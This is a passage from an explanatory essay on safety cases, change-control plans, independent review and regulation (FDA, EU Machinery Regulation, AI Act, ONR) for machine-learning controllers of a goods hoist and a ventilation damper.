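Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. The site should do this with the hoist unloaded and the brake on, and should practise it before an emergency. Rollback works only if the earlier version still suits the equipment. A model trained on readings from the old load sensor may behave badly with the new one. As Zhou and colleagues point out, restoring an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault or a change in friction. If the brake lining has worn thin, for example, the brake will still be weak after the earlier model is restored.

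### Change plans approved in advance

If every retrained model needs a full new review, a site may put off useful updates. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA, avoids some of these reviews by letting a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without applying again. The plans are based on a 2022 law, but the guidance on writing them is nonbinding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

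The current edition of that guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts, which the December 2024 edition describes in detail. A plan for a hoist could have the same structure.

| Part | What the FDA recommends | Example for the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | Retraining on the hoist's own logs, with the same inputs and outputs |
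| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and installing, with pass criteria fixed in advance | Retraining after every 20,000 new requests, then 2,995 simulated requests with a gate half closed and none unsafe |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Effects on interlock demands, brake wear and the operator's workload |

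The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. Comparing it only with the most recent one would allow performance to decline gradually. If each hoist model could make 10% more unsafe requests than the last and still pass, the seventh update could make nearly twice as many as the original.

If a new version fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't put the version into use. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will stop developers from learning too much about test data they reuse, and whether there are criteria for rolling back an update.

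One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition, and the manufacturer needs no new application if it follows the plan. In a second scenario, it makes the same kind of change but has to judge which answers are correct by a different standard, so it must apply again because the authorisation covers the method as well as the change. Likewise, the hoist's engineers would have to return to the reviewers if they began to use camera footage instead of the gate and motor sensors to decide which requests were unsafe.

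Under the scheme, changes to the plan itself usually need a new application too. A hoist plan should also exclude changes to the bounds, the check, the interlock and everything in the register of non-automated functions, because these protect people if retraining goes wrong.

### Locked models and continuous learning

A continuously learning controller updates itself while it works. The best argument for continuous learning is that the equipment changes even if the model doesn't. If a store fitted a new extractor hood, a locked damper controller trained beforehand would keep requesting openings suited to the old setup, perhaps for a year, while a learning controller could begin to adjust within days. The learning controller would also learn from rare events missing from the original training data. Google's cooling system saved more energy as its data grew, so the benefit can be large.

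The main argument against it is that the evidence goes out of date each time the model changes. Ruling out an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 55 days on the hoist. If the model changes every night, the site gets only 55 requests from each version. Even if all 55 are safe, they can only rule out unsafe rates above about 1 in 19. The Poisson test has the same problem, because a changing model has no constant rate of unsafe requests to test.

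Zhou and colleagues note that the chance of at least one violation over several rounds of updating is at most the sum of the chances for each round. With a limit of 1% per update, monthly updates would allow a chance of up to 12% a year, and daily updates would push the yearly bound above 100%, making it meaningless. Logs that omit the check's interventions can also mislead engineers, because a controller that the check repeatedly corrected will appear to have succeeded on its own.

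Regulators have been cautious so far. When the FDA issued the December 2024 edition, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA said it would consider plans for automatic updates and suggested that manufacturers define limits on those updates. The agency may become more flexible. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy.

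That trade requires monitoring that can detect a problem before it hurts anyone. It is a poor trade for the hoist, because a doubling of unsafe requests would usually not show up in the two-month count. A locked model should control the hoist while a copy with no connection to the brake learns from the same readings. Once a year, engineers could freeze the copy, test it under the change plan and install it if it passes. This would keep most of the benefit of learning but delay it.

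Continuous learning is easier to justify for the damper, because its steel stop limits closure to 30% whatever the model has learned. But the stop can't prevent motor wear, and it isn't enough during a spill or a fan failure. If the site allows the damper controller to keep learning, the count and total movement limits should stay fixed, and the controller should still have no control over the vapour detector that opens the damper.

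## Independent review: who accepts the safety case, by which rules, and how reviews fail

An engineer who wants the damper controller to keep learning shouldn't also decide whether the safety case allows it. She may know the solvent store better than anyone, but she has spent a year on the controller and wants the heat saving. The site's engineers should write the case, using evidence from the supplier. An independent reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and a senior manager who answers for any accident accepts it or sends it back.

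In some industries, an outside body also reviews safety. An oil company can't operate an installation in British waters until HSE has accepted its safety case, and nuclear sites need the regulator's permission for major steps. Nobody outside the site routinely reads the safety case for a goods hoist, so the site's own reviewer may be the only person who challenges it. IEC 61508 distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and requires more independence as the possible harm gets worse.

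The reviewer needs to understand both machine learning and the equipment being controlled. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on a seven-month project about AI in nuclear installations, stresses that operators and regulators both have to combine AI expertise with detailed knowledge of the application. A machine-learning specialist may not know how a brake lining wears, and a hoist engineer may not think to ask whether test data leaked into the training set. If no one person understands both, the site needs two reviewers who talk to each other.

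Suppliers can also obstruct a review unintentionally. ONR warns of intellectual property disputes when customers ask for evidence about a model or its training data. A site can delegate some governance work to its supplier but remains legally accountable. The hoist's owner should therefore make the purchase contract require this evidence, including failed tests, and notice of every new model version. If the supplier refuses, the owner can still write a protections-only case, which needs far less information about the model.

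### What the reviewer asks

| Claim | Question for the author | An answer that isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| A learned controller is justified | What does it do better than a simple written rule? | "It stays within its bounds" |
| The bounds are right | Who looked for dangers that no sensor measures? | A hazard log copied from another hoist |
| Unsafe requests are rare | How many test runs were there, including the failures? | "It is 99.9% accurate" |
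| The check and the interlock stop unsafe requests | Which single fault would disable both? | A certificate for each device |
| Operators refuse unsafe requests | How many planted requests did they refuse? | A year of approvals |
| The controller can't perform the non-automated functions | Who tried to make it do so on the installed equipment? | A wiring diagram |
| The case stays valid | What did the site do the last time a measurement crossed its threshold? | "None ever has" |

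The reviewer won't have time to check every document, so she should pick the claims that would do the most harm if false and trace each one to the original record. For the interlock, that means finding the technician's notes from the last proof test and asking him to show her how he did it. If he presses the gate contact with his finger, the failure probability in the safety case is wrong.

### Assurance 2.0

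Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach makes the search for objections part of writing the case. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they set a standard called indefeasibility, which requires the people judging the case to be confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

The doubts are recorded in the case as defeaters, or objections, which Adelard's templates also include. If the author can refute a defeater, she attaches her argument and evidence, and someone else may then challenge the refutation with another defeater. Refuted defeaters stay in the record so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. Some small doubts always remain, and they have to be listed in the case so that whoever accepts it knows which doubts she is accepting.

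Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower claims and side-claims are. This moves the uncertainty into the evidence and the side-claims, where a reviewer can find it.

One recommended way to judge a piece of evidence is to compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A run of 2,995 safe requests is about 15 times as likely from a controller that makes 1 unsafe request in 10,000 as from one that makes 1 in 1,000, so it is useful evidence for the lower rate. The finger test on the gate contact is as likely to pass with a bent lever as with a straight one, so a pass is no evidence about the lever.

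### A bent gate post

Suppose a reviewer visits the hoist and sees that the runtime check's gate sensor and the interlock's gate contact are bolted to the same post. A pallet truck could bend the post and leave both devices indicating that the gate is shut when it is open. She records this as a defeater against the claim that the interlock stops what the check misses.

The author replies that staff would notice a bent post. The reviewer asks for evidence, so a technician isolates the brake and uses a jig to push the post 8 mm out of line. Two supervisors walk past without noticing. Both devices report "shut" while the gate is open 10 cm. The reviewer upholds the defeater.

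The site's repair records show that trucks bend this post about once every five years. If the controller makes 20 unsafe requests a year, mostly with a gate open, one would almost certainly come before the next annual test. The hoist would then have an unsafe release about every five years, compared with one every 57 years in the earlier estimate that gave the check no credit. This can happen even if both devices are reliable, so their certificates wouldn't reveal it.

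The engineers move the interlock's contact into the gate's lock, where it can close only after the bolt has entered its socket. When they bend the post again, the bolt misses the socket and the brake stays on. The reviewer raises a second defeater, that a broken piece of bolt could stay in the socket and hold the contact closed. The author tests this by breaking off a bolt in a spare lock. The circuit that checks on each delivery that the contact has opened detects the fault and blocks the next release, which refutes the defeater.

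One remaining doubt is that a technician might someday fit a lock with a longer bolt, which could reach the socket even with the post out of line. The manager accepts this risk on the condition that the claim is reopened and the test repeated whenever the lock is changed. The record contains the author's first answer as well as the final one, so that the next person to suggest that "staff would notice" can see what happened when somebody checked.

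### Standards that are still drafts

As of December 2026, reviewers have little settled guidance on learned controllers. The main international document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. Like the IET, it distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment. Its third category is AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

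The hoist belongs in the second category as long as the gate and motor contacts provide the protection. The reviewer can then judge the interlock by established standards, which is a big practical advantage. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards don't yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. A shared case is harder to classify. If it relies on the model making no more than 1 unsafe request in 1,000, some of the protection depends on the model, regardless of the wiring.

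TR 5469 also repeats the IEC 61508 series' order of preference for reducing risk: first inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A reviewer can use this order to challenge a weak proposal. If the author proposes a better approval screen to catch leaning loads, the reviewer should ask why there isn't a cage around the goods to stop them from leaning.

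TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to follow it. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes the second part of TS 22440 as guidance and keeps the distinction between AI within a safety function and conventional protection around AI. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the specification together. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain examples of application, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Such a draft does not justify a supplier's claim that a controller "complies with TS 22440".

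### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The hoist carries only goods and nobody operates it from inside, so it counts as machinery, not a lift. Annex III sets requirements for control systems, with extra ones for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy.

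| Requirement | Applies to | How the examples could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving systems | The damper's steel stop at 30% |
| Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year | Self-evolving systems | The runtime check's log of refusals |
| People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | Self-evolving systems | The fallback, and the operator's own controls |
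| The risk assessment must set the limits of safety functions, and no change to settings or rules, even during learning, may create a hazard | All control systems | Bounds that the controller can't alter |
| A log of interventions and of safety software versions must be available for five years | All control systems | The version record |

These requirements fit the arrangement in the two examples quite well, but the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A supplier could argue that a locked model no longer evolves and is therefore exempt from the extra requirements. A careful reviewer would apply them anyway, since they add little burden. The reviewer should also ask for logs to be kept longer than a year, because comparing a new model with the original requires the original's records.

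The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess self-evolving machine-learning components that ensure a safety function. The hoist's learned controller should not need this assessment if the contacts provide the safety function. As with TR 5469, that argument is weaker if the safety case depends on the model being reliable.

The AI Act, passed in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product needs outside assessment. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second half of that definition could include a controller that performs no safety function but can still cause an accident.

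Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight in proportion to the risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. Article 14 sets no limit on how often an overseer may miss a dangerous output. A panel with a refuse button and a stop button could meet much of its wording while the operator approves nearly everything, so the site still needs the measurements from planted requests. The designer also has to define "halt" for each machine. For the hoist it means applying the brake, but if the damper simply stops where it is, the store may not be safe.

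The European Union's 2026 Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, changing which products Article 14 applies to and when. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which also sets out the new dates. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, quotes the recital that moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's technical obligations don't apply directly to products in Section B.

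| AI system | Source of its high-risk requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a listed use, such as critical infrastructure | AI Act, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a passenger lift or medical device | AI Act, including Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery, such as a goods hoist | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission adds AI requirements | The Commission has until August 2028 |

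The same brake controller could therefore be subject to Article 14 on a passenger lift but not on a goods hoist. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market before the Act's application date for it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date.

This division was a compromise. The European Parliament tried to exempt AI in all the regulated product sectors because those sectors already had safety laws, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Machinery left the Act's direct scope, while lifts, toys and medical devices stayed in it.

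Critics think machine operators lost out. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The commentary argues that the Machinery Regulation has nothing equivalent to the AI Act's obligations on matters such as data governance and quality management. The complaint is fair about training data but less so about records, because the Regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to log their decisions. In May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, Taylor Wessing (2026) described a stopgap in which manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Standards can help manufacturers show that they meet the law, but they can't add obligations missing from it.

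### What the British nuclear regulator found in 2026

ONR's 2026 project followed on from the exercise that produced the mock safety case for a robotic glovebox. It covered the use of AI to inspect X-ray images of welds for defects and to characterise nuclear waste, either by judging how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops or by identifying items for sorting. The target for weld inspection was the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. A system could meet this target by finding 29 out of 29 defects, according to the formula for acceptance tests.

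ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but says that whether they are safe enough depends on designs that don't exist yet. These findings aren't a formal regulatory position. They also come from an easier problem than the hoist's, because all the models were trained by supervised learning on images and stayed fixed after training. ONR notes that such narrow models are easier to validate than those that learn by trial and error.

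The sorting proposal shows why a reviewer has to ask which errors a second layer can catch. People currently sort the waste without putting anything in the wrong category. The AI detects about 80% of the items it should. A conventional gamma detector then checks the radioactivity of the items the AI identified, so it can catch items the AI picked out wrongly but not those it missed. Selective confirmation on the hoist has the same gap.

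Adelard wrote two studies for ONR, both dated March 2026. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) puts a system that controls a single actuator in a category called "limited control", between advice and full autonomy. It offers three top-level claims to choose from:

- The equipment can tolerate any output from the AI.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other components or people prevent it.
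- The AI could cause a hazard, but its use prevents greater risks.

The damper with its steel stop comes close to the first claim in normal operation, and the hoist needs the second. The third suits something like a robot that keeps people out of a radioactive area.

Adelard points out that bounds alone can't justify using AI, because a random number generator behind the same bounds would be just as safe. The author also has to show that AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. The damper controller may fail this test on its invented figures. A plate fixed at 30%, with a vapour detector to open it, would meet the site limit and save all the heat that the stop allows. The learned controller would have to offer another benefit, such as opening the damper before a predictable rise in vapour. If it can't, the reviewer should recommend the fixed plate.

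Adelard argues that a model's own confidence score isn't a probability and shouldn't enter a reliability calculation, and that monitors for unfamiliar inputs should carry little weight at present. It also calls for complete revalidation after almost any change to the training process, since even the order of the training data can affect the resulting model. ONR's report states that not every change requires complete revalidation. These positions are compatible if the site separates retraining from other changes. Replacing the operator's screen may need only a small review, but retraining the hoist model should require a new review of everything that depends on how the model behaves.

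The second study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates risk by how much a failure affects safety functions and how easily conventional monitors or people can detect it.

| Effect on safety functions | Failures are detectable | Failures are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

One controller can belong in more than one cell. If it requests a release while a gate is open, a switch can detect the mistake, so the risk is medium. If it requests a release while a load is leaning against the shaft wall, and no sensor detects the lean, the risk is high. The reviewer should rate each hazard separately, because one rating for "the hoist" would hide the high risk.

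The table leaves out how often failures occur, which Adelard considers hard to determine for AI. It can therefore help decide where to look first, but not how reliable an interlock must be. Adelard proposes deploying AI in stages, starting with systems that have minimal effect on safety. The next stage includes components with limited control, hard limits on their outputs and conventional monitors. The hoist and the damper fit this stage. Adelard considers the nuclear industry still early in the first phase of the research this requires, and finds current AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment.

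### Nimrod: a reviewer who didn't read the reports

The strongest evidence that a safety case can be worse than having none is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had drawn it up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

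The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as documentation of what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and didn't tell its customer this at the handover meeting. The hazard log included a fire in the part of the aircraft where investigators later placed the probable source of the actual fire, but the assessors had rated that hazard improbable.

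The review of the Nimrod safety case failed as badly as the writing. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ didn't read BAE's reports, sent a poorly briefed representative to the acceptance meeting, and later supported the work anyway. The case still had an author, an independent adviser and a customer who accepted it, so a site that checks only for those three signatures would have passed it.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, proportionate, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. For the hoist, the first page should give the number of open hazards and unresolved defeaters. The reviewer should also have to record what she inspected and which documents she read, and the manager should ask her about one of those documents before signing. These steps don't guarantee a good review, but a reviewer who hasn't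 opened the reports would struggle to answer the manager's question.

### Leveson: looking for evidence that the system is safe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that asking someone to make the case that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Her objection applies even to honest and competent authors. She argues that safety analysts should instead set out to find ways the system could cause harm.

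This convincingly explains how the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could study the aircraft for four years and still miss the danger. Defeaters are the best answer available, because they give objections an official place in the case. But an author can still be biased in choosing defeaters, so the hoist's reviewer should write some of her own before reading the author's. She could also spend a few days arguing the opposite case, for example that the hoist will drop a load within five years, and check how much of the existing evidence fits that case equally well.

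The site should count how many defeaters the reviewer upholds. If she has reviewed five versions of the safety case and never found anything that needed changing, the versions may have been excellent, or she may have stopped looking for problems.

### Does any of this prevent accidents?

Leveson also complained that nobody had carefully evaluated whether safety cases work, and that question still has no good answer. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and listed the evidence, counter-evidence and caveats for each. Such a survey can show why experienced people value safety cases, but not whether safety cases reduce accidents.

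The history of offshore oil doesn't show whether safety cases reduce accidents either. British platforms had to have safety cases from 1993, but that wasn't the only change after the Piper Alpha disaster. Rules from 1989 required emergency valves on pipelines, and HSE took over responsibility for offshore safety in 1991. If accidents became less frequent, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

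An experiment to test whether safety cases reduce unsafe releases would take too long. If 100 hoists without safety cases each averaged one unsafe release every 57 years, and safety cases halved that rate in another 100 hoists, the two groups together would have about 2.6 unsafe releases a year. Researchers would need to observe about 68 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, which would take roughly 26 years.

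The lack of evidence is a reason to keep a safety case short and not to let it take money from measures with more direct effects, such as the cage around the goods or the gate contact's wiring. It isn't a good reason to do without a safety case, because somebody still has to decide whether the hoist controller may release the brake. Without a written argument, that decision would rest on the same assumptions, and anyone checking it would be less likely to find the bad ones.

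A site can at least estimate how many errors its reviews miss. Before the reviewer starts, someone could plant ten errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a wrong test interval or two devices with a shared power supply. Suppose the reviewer finds seven of the ten, along with 14 real errors. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 20 real errors, and the reviewer missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because whoever plants the errors can only include kinds they have thought of.
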